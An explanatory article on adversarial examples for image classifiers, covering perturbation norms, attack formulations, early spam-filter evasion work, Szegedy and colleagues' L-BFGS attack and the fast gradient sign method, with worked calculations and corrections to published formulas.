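# Adversarial examples for images: small worst-case perturbations, gradient attacks and minimax training

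## What an adversarial example is, and the problem an attacker solves

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered by a small amount so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. With images, the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, give the example of a photograph of a pig that a neural network labels an airliner after a faint pattern resembling noise is added. They point out that truly random noise fools a network only a small fraction of the time, while a pattern computed from the network itself fools it often. An attacker computes that pattern by solving an optimisation problem.

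### Images, classifiers and the loss

A computer stores an image as a list of integers from 0 to 255, with one per pixel for a grey-scale picture and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. Researchers usually divide these by 255, so an image becomes a vector x of d pixel values, each between 0 and 1.

Most experiments on adversarial images use one of three public datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane, so d = 3,072. ImageNet has larger colour photographs in 1,000 classes. At the usual input size of 224 × 224 pixels, d = 150,528.

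A classifier is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, the weights θ, that turns x into one score per class. These scores z₁, …, z_K are the logits. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

One can read p_k as the probability the network assigns to class k, and the predicted label is the class with the largest p_k.

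Both the person training the network and the person attacking it need a measure of how wrong it is. The natural choice is 0 for a correct label and 1 for an incorrect one, but Grosse, in *Training a Classifier*, explains why this is useless for optimisation. Unless the classifier sits exactly on the boundary between two classes, a tiny change to a weight leaves the label as it was. The error is therefore a step function, flat almost everywhere, with a derivative of zero. The same holds for a tiny change to a pixel. Practitioners substitute a smooth measure, usually the cross-entropy loss:

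L(θ, x, y) = −log p_y

where y is the correct class and the logarithm is the natural one. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. At 0.60 the loss is 0.51, at 0.01 it is 4.6, and at 0.00001 it is 11.5. An attacker who has pushed the probability from 0.99 down to 0.60 has not yet changed the label, and an error count would register no progress at all. The loss has risen fiftyfold.

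Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss L, using the gradient of L with respect to θ. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixels. This input gradient, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel value. If an entry equals 2, raising that pixel value by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.02.

A classifier with a single layer, z = Wx + b, makes the contrast concrete. Grosse gives the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits as p − t, where t is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. By the chain rule,

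∂L/∂W = (p − t)xᵀ  (used in training)

∂L/∂x = Wᵀ(p − t)  (the input gradient)

The first expression uses the pixels to calculate a correction to the weights, while the second uses the weights to calculate a change to the pixels. A deep network requires applying the chain rule through many layers, but the calculation is of the same kind, and an attacker can get the input gradient with about as much computation as one training step on one image. Both gradients shrink towards zero when the network is right and very confident. This is fine for training, since the network needs no more work on such an image, but it makes attacks harder because attackers generally start from these images.

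### The size of a perturbation

The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a vector with as many entries as the image x, and submits x + δ. Most papers measure the size of δ with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the δᵢ².

Suppose an attacker changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which is eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. This perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, or about 0.031, and an ℓ2 norm of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. If the attacker instead changes a single value from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest alone, the ℓ2 norm falls to 1 but the ℓ∞ norm rises to 1. An ℓ∞ limit therefore allows small changes to every value but no large change to any of them, while an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few values. In *Towards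 Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) also use an ℓ0 distance, which counts the altered pixels, and note that none of the three matches human perception perfectly.

The perturbation limit, ε, is the largest norm the attacker's perturbation may have. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the usual values are those of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). RobustBench took these values from earlier literature, and they are meant to be small enough that no perturbation within the limit changes an image's true label. The usual limit for MNIST is much larger because its digits are nearly pure black and white and remain legible under heavy distortion.

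| Dataset | Pixel values | Classes | Customary ℓ∞ limit | ℓ2 norm if every value changes by that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,000 | 4/255 | 6.09 |

An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 is also common for CIFAR-10. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by only about 2.3/255.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) disputes these numbers, calling 8/255 on CIFAR-10 unrealistically strong. In its experiments, even simple detection algorithms spotted nearly all of the images altered by AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind the RobustBench ranking. Other attacks with similar success rates were much harder to detect. The paper adds that gradient-based attacks seem to become more detectable as resolution grows, so results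 on tiny images may not carry over to large ones.

This is an argument against treating 8/255 as a model of a real attacker, who would want to stay unnoticed. It is a weaker argument against using the limit as a common standard for comparison. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm limits match real threats poorly and that a network robust within them may fail elsewhere. They defend the limits because a network that fails against small, well-defined perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

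### Two ways to state the attacker's problem

With a limit in hand, the attacker can look for the most damaging perturbation inside it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Alternatively, the attacker can drop the limit and look for the smallest perturbation that works at all:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to the classifier giving x + δ a label other than y

In both cases x + δ must be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Strictly, the values must also be whole multiples of 1/255. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem first and then round the result. Rounding slightly weakens the attack, and this matters most when the perturbation is very small.

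Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call the first version the inner maximisation because in robust training it is nested inside a minimisation over the weights. The second version gives more information about each image. If an image's smallest successful perturbation has norm 0.02, it withstands every limit below 0.02 and no limit above it, whereas solving the first version gives an answer for only one ε.

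An attacker who wants a wrong label usually maximizes the loss, but a point with a higher loss can still have the right label. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. At one point within the perturbation limit, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so the label is right and the loss is 0.92. At another, they are 0.45, 0.54 and 0.01, so the label is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. An attacker who looked only for the highest loss could end at the first point and miss the second. A loss below 0.69 guarantees a right label, because the correct class has more than half the probability. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 guarantees a wrong label, because the correct class has less than a tenth of the probability. Between these two values, the attacker has to check the label itself.

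The step function is also a problem in the second version, where it appears in the constraint. Carlini and Wagner replace the requirement on the label with a smooth function that is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded, and minimise a weighted sum of that function and the norm.

The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t in advance and minimises L(θ, x + δ, t) to make the network predict t. The difficulty depends on t, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so resistance to untargeted attacks is a stronger claim than resistance to targeted ones.

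Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the complete model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but may be able to submit images and see the probabilities or only the winning label, or may know something about the training data. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a defence should hold even when the adversary knows how it works. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box attacker under the same perturbation limit, but not the reverse.

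### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and failed attacks

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the limit. Since δ = 0 is within the limit, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy can be far lower than clean accuracy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The 0% is exact because the attack produced a valid adversarial example for every test image that the network had labelled correctly, and anyone can check each example by running the network on it once.

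A robust accuracy above zero is harder to establish, because it is a claim about every allowed perturbation. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so the number of allowed images can reach 17 to the power 3,072, which has 3,780 digits. Nobody can try them all. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact robust accuracy under such limits is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Random sampling also helps little. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, where a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

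An attack is a guided search through this set, and it can fail even when the set contains an adversarial example. It may take steps of the wrong size, stop too early, settle on a local maximum of the loss, or follow a gradient that carries no useful information. A failed attack therefore does not show that the image is safe.

Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack succeeds on 400 of those 900. The network's robust accuracy is then at most 50%. A second attack that succeeds on 60 of the remaining 500 lowers this bound to 44%, and a third might lower it again. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and its tightness depends on the attacks tried. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the limit changes the network's label for an image.

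The upper bound can be quite loose. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compares two attacks on the same MNIST network under an ℓ2 limit. One of them is projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps along the input gradient. The two attacks gave upper bounds on robust accuracy that differed by over 22%. The network had been trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and running only the weaker attack would have greatly overstated its ℓ2 robustness.

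A robust accuracy is also hard to interpret without its norm and limit. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged the robust accuracies of the RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10. The mean was 53.44% for the 98 networks ranked at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and 76.36% for the 20 ranked at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Bunzel regards the ℓ2 limit as the weaker threat, which probably explains much of the gap, but the two groups contain different networks, so the averages cannot separate the effect of the threat from that of the networks.

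## 2004 to 2013: evasion of spam filters and the discovery in deep networks

The first researchers to study small, deliberate changes that defeat a trained classifier worked on e-mail spam filters. Spammers had learned to get past statistical filters by adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described this contest as a mathematical game between a filter and a spammer.

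### Spam filters

Their filter was naive Bayes, which treats the words of a message as independent pieces of evidence. Each word contributes a fixed number to a total, depending on how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and the filter blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. A spammer who knows these numbers looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. This is the smallest-perturbation problem again, with the cost of edits in place of a norm. It is NP-hard in general, though Dalvi and colleagues found a fast approximation. If the spammer can only add words, and every word has the same cost, the best strategy is to start with the words that lower the total most.

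They tried this on a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form, and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. They then built a second filter that estimates how likely it is that an optimal spammer produced each incoming message by disguising another one, and counts this as evidence of spam. This filter missed 93 of the 481 spam messages.

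That success depends on the spammer behaving as the filter's designer assumed. When both sides kept adapting in the word-adding game, their strategies never stabilized. Innocent words became suspicious once spammers used them, so spammers dropped them, and the words became innocent again.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real spammers rarely know the filter's parameters. Their attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message and can send test messages to see which get through. The attacker changes the blocked message into the accepted one a word at a time until it gets through, so the last word changed must affect the filter's decision. To disguise the blocked message with few changes, the attacker then starts from an accepted message and repeatedly undoes one change, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the filter still accepts the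 result. Lowd and Meek proved that the final message never has more than twice the minimum number of changes, even though determining whether a given word matters can be NP-hard.

They tested it on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the median attack on naive Bayes changed 34 words and took about 25,000 queries. Against a maximum-entropy filter, it changed 12 words and took about 10,000 queries. These medians exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that flipped the verdict, which were 16.3% of all runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy.

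Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns* that spammers began putting their text inside attached images in 2005. When filters started to extract the text, the spammers covered it with random noise. They altered the images to defeat the filters, but did not use the filters to compute the alterations.

### A gradient attack with a distance limit

Both spam attacks exploit the fact that in a linear classifier, each feature pushes the score in the same direction whatever the other features are. In a nonlinear classifier the direction can change from one input to the next. In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues published *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which handles this case by following the gradient of the classifier's score. Let g(x) be that score, high for malicious inputs and low for legitimate ones, and let x⁰ be the malicious input the attacker wants to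 disguise. The attacker's problem is then:

minimise g(x) over x, subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance suited to the application. Biggio and colleagues push the score as low as possible instead of stopping at the boundary, because a defender could stop an attack that barely crosses it by shifting the threshold slightly.

The algorithm takes a small step against the gradient. If the step takes the point past the distance limit, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the allowed set. It repeats these steps until the objective stops improving. Projected gradient descent, later the standard attack on image classifiers, uses the same loop.

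The gradient depends on the classifier. For a linear classifier, it is the weight vector, which is the same for every input. A support vector machine (SVM) scores an input by its similarity to selected training examples, so its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of those similarities. For a network with one hidden layer and an output g between 0 and 1, the gradient contains the factor g(1 − g), which almost vanishes when g is close to 0 or 1.

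Descent can also lead into regions with no training data, where nothing has constrained the score. It may get stuck there at a point that the classifier still calls malicious. The authors therefore added a term that rewards closeness to known legitimate examples:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate examples xᵢ. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ, h sets how close x must be, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. The authors call this term the mimicry component.

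They illustrated the attack on MNIST digits, using a linear SVM trained on 100 images to tell 3 from 7. The attacker could change the grey levels by a total of 5,000, equivalent to turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. With λ = 0, the SVM soon labelled the altered 3 as a 7, although it only slightly resembled one. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

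Their main experiment attacked a classifier that detected malicious PDF files by counting keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. An attacker who trained a substitute classifier on only 100 sample files did nearly as well as one with full knowledge of the target. Neural networks seemed much more robust at first, but the authors traced this to vanishing gradients, which stopped the descent after a few steps. The attack succeeded far more often with the mimicry term. Later defences of image classifiers appeared robust for a similar reason.

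By 2013 this work already included a perturbation limit, a gradient attack on nonlinear classifiers, a projection step and attacks through a substitute model. It also suggested adding the generated attacks to the training set. However, it had no results on deep networks or photographs. Its only image experiment used a linear classifier on two digits, its neural networks had a single hidden layer and took keyword counts as input, and its substitute models were of the same type as their targets.

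Biggio and Roli count the spam attacks of 2004 and 2005 as the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers, and call it a misconception that the field began in 2014. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) finds that the researchers behind recent work on deep networks seem unaware of the earlier research. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls the discoveries by Biggio's and Szegedy's groups concurrent. He accepts that Biggio's group published first, but says his earliest written record of Szegedy's work is an e-mail from 2012. Goodfellow co-authored Szegedy's paper and says he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write it.

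The attack method is older than many deep-learning papers acknowledged. The finding that an accurate deep network fails on photographs with changes nobody can see was new, and it drew attention partly because of its timing. As Goodfellow points out, mistakes were normal in machine learning until about 2013, when networks began to match people on some benchmarks and strange mistakes started to stand out.

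### The smallest change that produces a chosen label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, pose the smallest-perturbation problem for a targeted attack, with l as the target class and r as the perturbation:

minimise ‖r‖₂ over r, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here f(x + r) is the predicted label and m is the number of pixel values. Solving this exactly is hard in general, so they move the requirement on the label into the objective:

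minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) over r, subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The constant c sets how heavily the objective penalizes larger perturbations. If c is very large, leaving the image unchanged minimizes the objective, and the attack fails. If c is very small, the network assigns the target label, but the perturbation is larger than necessary.

Suppose there are two classes, and that after a perturbation of length r in the best direction, the logit of the correct class leads that of the target by 2 − 4r. The attack works once r exceeds 0.5. The loss is log(1 + exp(2 − 4r)), and setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero gives the following:

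| c | Best r | Target label reached? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | no |
| just under 2 | just over 0.5 | yes |
| 1 | 0.77 | yes |
| 0.1 | 1.42 | yes |

The largest c for which the attack succeeds gives the smallest successful perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues describe searching for the minimum c, but this seems to be a slip, since c multiplies the norm in their formula. They note that the procedure is exact for a convex loss, like the one in this example. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the search is approximate, and a smaller successful perturbation may exist.

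For each value of c they use L-BFGS, a general-purpose minimisation method. Plain gradient descent uses only the gradient at the current point, while L-BFGS also compares the gradients at its last few points to estimate how the slope is changing and choose a better next step. It does not store the full table of second derivatives, which would have more than 22 billion entries for an image of 150,528 values. A box-constrained version keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

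### Ostriches, cars and digits

The best-known result concerns AlexNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet. The researchers altered photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly, and it labelled every altered image they displayed "ostrich". They say they chose these examples at random. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps, and the differences had to be magnified tenfold to show in print. The researchers also attacked a car detector built on a network with about a billion parameters, which had learned from some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. It stopped recognising cars after similarly faint changes. They report that for every network and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original.

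Their detailed measurements come from six small MNIST classifiers. Three were linear, with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty λ that keeps weights small. Two were networks with two hidden layers, each layer having 100 units in one network and 200 in the other. The sixth was a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The table gives the average distortion needed to make each classifier fail on every training image. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the ℓ2 norm of the change divided by 28 for a 784-pixel image.

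| Classifier | Test error | Average distortion | Equivalent ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Network 100-100 | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Network 200-200 | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

Heavy weight decay more than doubled the distortion needed to fool the linear classifiers, but it also nearly tripled their test error. The autoencoder had a better tradeoff, since fooling it took about 40% more distortion than the average for the two networks and it made only slightly more errors.

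### The first measurements of transfer

The images made for each classifier were then tested on the other five. In the next table, the row is the classifier the images were made for, the column is the classifier under attack, and the entry is the share of images it got wrong. The last two rows show results for random Gaussian noise, for comparison.

| Source | Linear 0.0001 | Linear 0.01 | Linear 1 | 100-100 | 200-200 | Autoencoder |
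|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 0.0001 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear 0.01 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear 1 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-100 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-200 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Noise, 0.1 | 5.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
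| Noise, 0.3 | 15.6% | 11.3% | 22.7% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

The linear classifier with λ = 1 misclassifies 21.2% of the unaltered training images, so its 21.1% error on images made for the 100-100 network is not evidence of transfer. The images made for that linear classifier transfer best, but they also have the largest distortion, 0.14. The networks' columns are easier to interpret because both networks label every unaltered training image correctly. The 100-100 network misclassifies 20.3% of the images made for the 200-200 network, which have a distortion of 0.065. It misclassifies none of the images with noise of 0.1 and only 5% of those with noise of 0.3.

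All six classifiers had learned from the same images, which might explain the shared mistakes. A further experiment tested this by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. Two networks of different shapes trained on the first half and a third trained on the second. All three had an error of about 2% on the test images before the images were distorted.

| Images made for the 100-100 network trained on the first half | Error of a differently shaped network, same half | Error of a 100-100 network, other half |
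|---|---|---|
| Minimum distortion, average 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same direction, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Transfer to the network trained on other data is weak at the minimum distortion, because the image has only just crossed the boundary of the network it was made for, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further out. Enlarging the distortion by more than half raises the error to 43%, while noise of the same size has almost no effect. The two networks had no training images in common, so they must have learned similar weaknesses from the digits in general. However, these were small networks without convolutional layers, and the paper has no comparable table for AlexNet. Later work turned transfer into a practical attack on models whose weights the attacker cannot see.

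### A bound for each layer, and training on the failures

To find out where the instability comes from, Szegedy and colleagues asked how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. For layer k they sought a number L_k such that

‖φ_k(x) − φ_k(x + r)‖ ≤ L_k‖r‖ for all x and r

where φ_k is the function the layer computes. Such a number is a Lipschitz bound. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W and sets negative results to zero, the largest singular value of W will do, because setting negatives to zero never increases a difference. The bounds of successive layers multiply. For AlexNet's five convolutional layers they obtained 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and for its three fully connected layers 3.12, 4 and 4. The product of these eight numbers is about 793,000.

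A product that large allows a tiny change in the image to cause a huge change in the output, but it does not show that any image behaves this way. The paper acknowledges this and adds that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples. It suggests penalising the bounds during training, an idea that later work on certificates also uses.

They also trained a 100-100 network on the ordinary images mixed with a pool of adversarial examples, part of which they kept replacing with new ones. On unaltered test images, its error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training. The error improved only when they generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer as well as for the images, and those for the higher layers seemed the most useful. They did not report whether the retrained network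 resisted a new attack.

### Pockets, and why they were a surprise

Szegedy and colleagues found that deep networks can be unreliable on images very close to a training image. Researchers had taken it for granted that networks would be reliable there, since a tiny change normally leaves the object the same. This seemed safer than their other expectation, that networks would generalise to images far from the training data in pixel space, such as the same object from a new angle.

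To reconcile this with the networks' low test error, they suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability, so that test images almost never fall into one, yet the pockets are so dense that one lies near virtually every test image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which a random draw from the number line almost surely misses even though there are rationals arbitrarily close to every point. The noise experiments fit the claim that the pockets have low probability. In one, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

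The comparison cannot be literal. A network's scores change continuously with the pixels, so a correctly labelled image with a clear lead for the right class has some space around it free of adversarial examples. The paper's experiment with enlarged distortions is also hard to reconcile with small pockets. The original network still misclassified every image when the distortion was increased from about 0.06 to 0.1 in the same direction. If the pockets were small, at least some of the images should have come out on the far side. The linear explanation, proposed a year later, involved no pockets.

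Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the paper to a reading group in November 2014. In his *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, he finds the Lipschitz bounds unpersuasive as an explanation, because they are only upper limits and describe the whole input space instead of the neighbourhood of an image. He also doubts the retraining result, because retraining might only have moved the adversarial examples elsewhere.

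Shalizi suggested that the networks were doing exactly what they had been trained to do. A training set is a collection of isolated points with large gaps between them, and the usual objective does not require sensible behaviour inside the gaps. The number of points needed to fill a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so even 10 million images leave large gaps. Shalizi's stated reason, that 10 million is far fewer than the number of dimensions of the input space, is wrong for images of 150,528 values. David Choi, a member of the audience, wondered whether high dimension alone was the cause. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface, so most images might lie close to some boundary between classes.

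Both ideas would apply to far more than deep networks, and Shalizi wanted someone to try the same attack on a support vector machine (SVM). Biggio and colleagues had attacked SVMs the year before. The MNIST table also gave some evidence that the weakness extended beyond deep networks, since the linear classifier with the lightest weight decay failed at an average distortion of 0.062, almost the same as the 0.058 and 0.065 of the two networks.

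## 2014 and 2015: the linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

In Szegedy's MNIST experiments, plain linear classifiers also failed on adversarial examples, which was hard to explain by the complexity of deep networks. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the failures to linearity, arguing that modern networks are close enough to linear to share the weakness of a linear function with many inputs. They used this idea to derive an attack that needs only one gradient, so generating adversarial examples for training took little compute.

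### Why many tiny changes add up

An 8-bit image cannot record brightness differences smaller than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should not react when every pixel value changes by less than that. A linear classifier may react strongly all the same. Its score is wᵀx, the sum of the pixel values after each has been multiplied by its weight, and a perturbation δ changes the score by

wᵀδ = w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d

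If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, each term is at most ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches that maximum in every term at once by setting δᵢ to ε where wᵢ is positive and to −ε where it is negative:

δ = ε·sign(w), which gives wᵀδ = ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The paper writes the perturbation as sign(w). The missing ε is a slip, because the paper correctly gives the shift as εmn for n inputs and an average weight magnitude of m.

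Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 inputs and weights that all have magnitude 0.01, and ε is 8/255. With the fast gradient sign method, each pixel value contributes only 0.0003 to the change in the score, but the contributions all have the same sign and add up to 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel and the sum is typically about 0.017, which is smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. This is why random noise rarely fools a classifier, even though both perturbations change every pixel value by the same amount and so have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. For an ImageNet picture of 150,528 values, the factor would be 388.

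Whether a shift of 0.96 changes the label depends on the score it has to overcome. A two-class linear classifier with bias b goes by the sign of wᵀx + b, so the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that flips the label has size

|wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖₁

The perturbation needed to flip an image's class is its score divided by ‖w‖₁, which is 30.72 in the example. An image with a score of 0.5 therefore flips at about 4/255, and one with a score of 2 at about 17/255. Goodfellow and colleagues concentrated on ‖w‖₁, which grows with the number of pixels. Their critics later pointed out that the score can grow as well.

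### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not a linear function of its pixels, but over a short distance the input gradient g = ∇ₓL gives a linear approximation to its loss:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δᵀg

Maximising the right-hand side under an ℓ∞ limit is the same problem as before, with g in place of w. The exact solution is

δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. (The paper writes J for the loss.) It needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas the L-BFGS attack of the previous year solved a fresh optimisation problem for each image.

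Under an ℓ2 limit the answer is different. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that δᵀg is at most ‖δ‖₂‖g‖₂, with equality when δ points along g. The best perturbation is therefore

δ = ε·g / ‖g‖₂

with a predicted rise of ε‖g‖₂. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) records the name "Fast Gradient L2" for this version. If an image had two pixel values and a gradient of (4, 3), FGSM with ε = 0.01 would change both values by 0.01, for a predicted rise of 0.07. The ℓ2 version with the same ε would change them by 0.008 and 0.006, for a predicted rise of 0.05. FGSM ignores how large each entry of the gradient is and uses only its sign, while the ℓ2 version spends more of its allowance on the pixels that matter most.

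The illustration of FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* became the best-known picture in the field. GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. This ε corresponds to one brightness step of an 8-bit image on the scale of GoogLeNet's inputs. GoogLeNet labelled the sign pattern alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence.

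Results on whole test sets followed the same pattern. Most of the networks in these experiments were maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its input.

| Classifier | Dataset | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

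The ε of 0.25 is slightly below the usual MNIST limit of 0.3. The CIFAR-10 images had a standard deviation of about 0.5 after preprocessing, so the ε of 0.1 in the last row is not comparable with the usual limit of 8/255.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude attack as evidence for their explanation. Its success is evidence that the loss rises in the direction of the gradient, but not that it keeps rising at the predicted rate. According to the 2018 survey, FGSM produced an error of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for every ε from 2 to 32 brightness steps. In a linear classifier, a perturbation sixteen times as large shifts the score sixteen times as far, so the error should have climbed towards 100%. The linear approximation therefore probably broke down in that network well before the larger values of ε.

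### Training a linear classifier against the attack

For logistic regression the linear approximation to the score is exact, so one can write down the worst case and train on it directly. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the classifier give label 1 the probability σ(wᵀx + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The ordinary loss is

softplus(−y(wᵀx + b)), where softplus(z) = log(1 + exp(z))

The attacker wants to lower y(wᵀx + b), which measures how safely the classifier is on the right side. The best perturbation is −εy·sign(w), and it lowers this quantity by ε‖w‖₁ for either label. The worst-case loss is therefore

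softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(wᵀx + b))

The paper prints softplus(y(ε‖w‖₁ − wᵀx − b)) instead. The two formulas are equal when y = 1, but when y = −1 the printed one becomes softplus(wᵀx + b − ε‖w‖₁), so the attack reduces the loss. For example, if ε‖w‖₁ = 0.96 and an image has y(wᵀx + b) = 2, its loss is 0.13 before the attack and should be 0.30 after it, but the printed formula gives 0.05 when y = −1. The error seems to come from the paper's remark that the sign of the gradient is −sign(w), which is true only when y = 1.

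An ordinary logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits perturbed by FGSM at ε = 0.25.

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles L1 weight decay, which adds the penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the training loss. Weight decay pushes the weights toward zero with the same force λ whatever the classifier has learned. In the adversarial loss, the term is inside the softplus, so its force is ε·σ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(wᵀx + b)). In the example above, σ is 0.26 for an image with y(wᵀx + b) = 2 and about 0.0001 for one with y(wᵀx + b) = 10, so the force almost disappears once the classifier is confident enough in the correct label. The classifier may never become that confident, and if it fits its data badly, adversarial training will make the fit worse.

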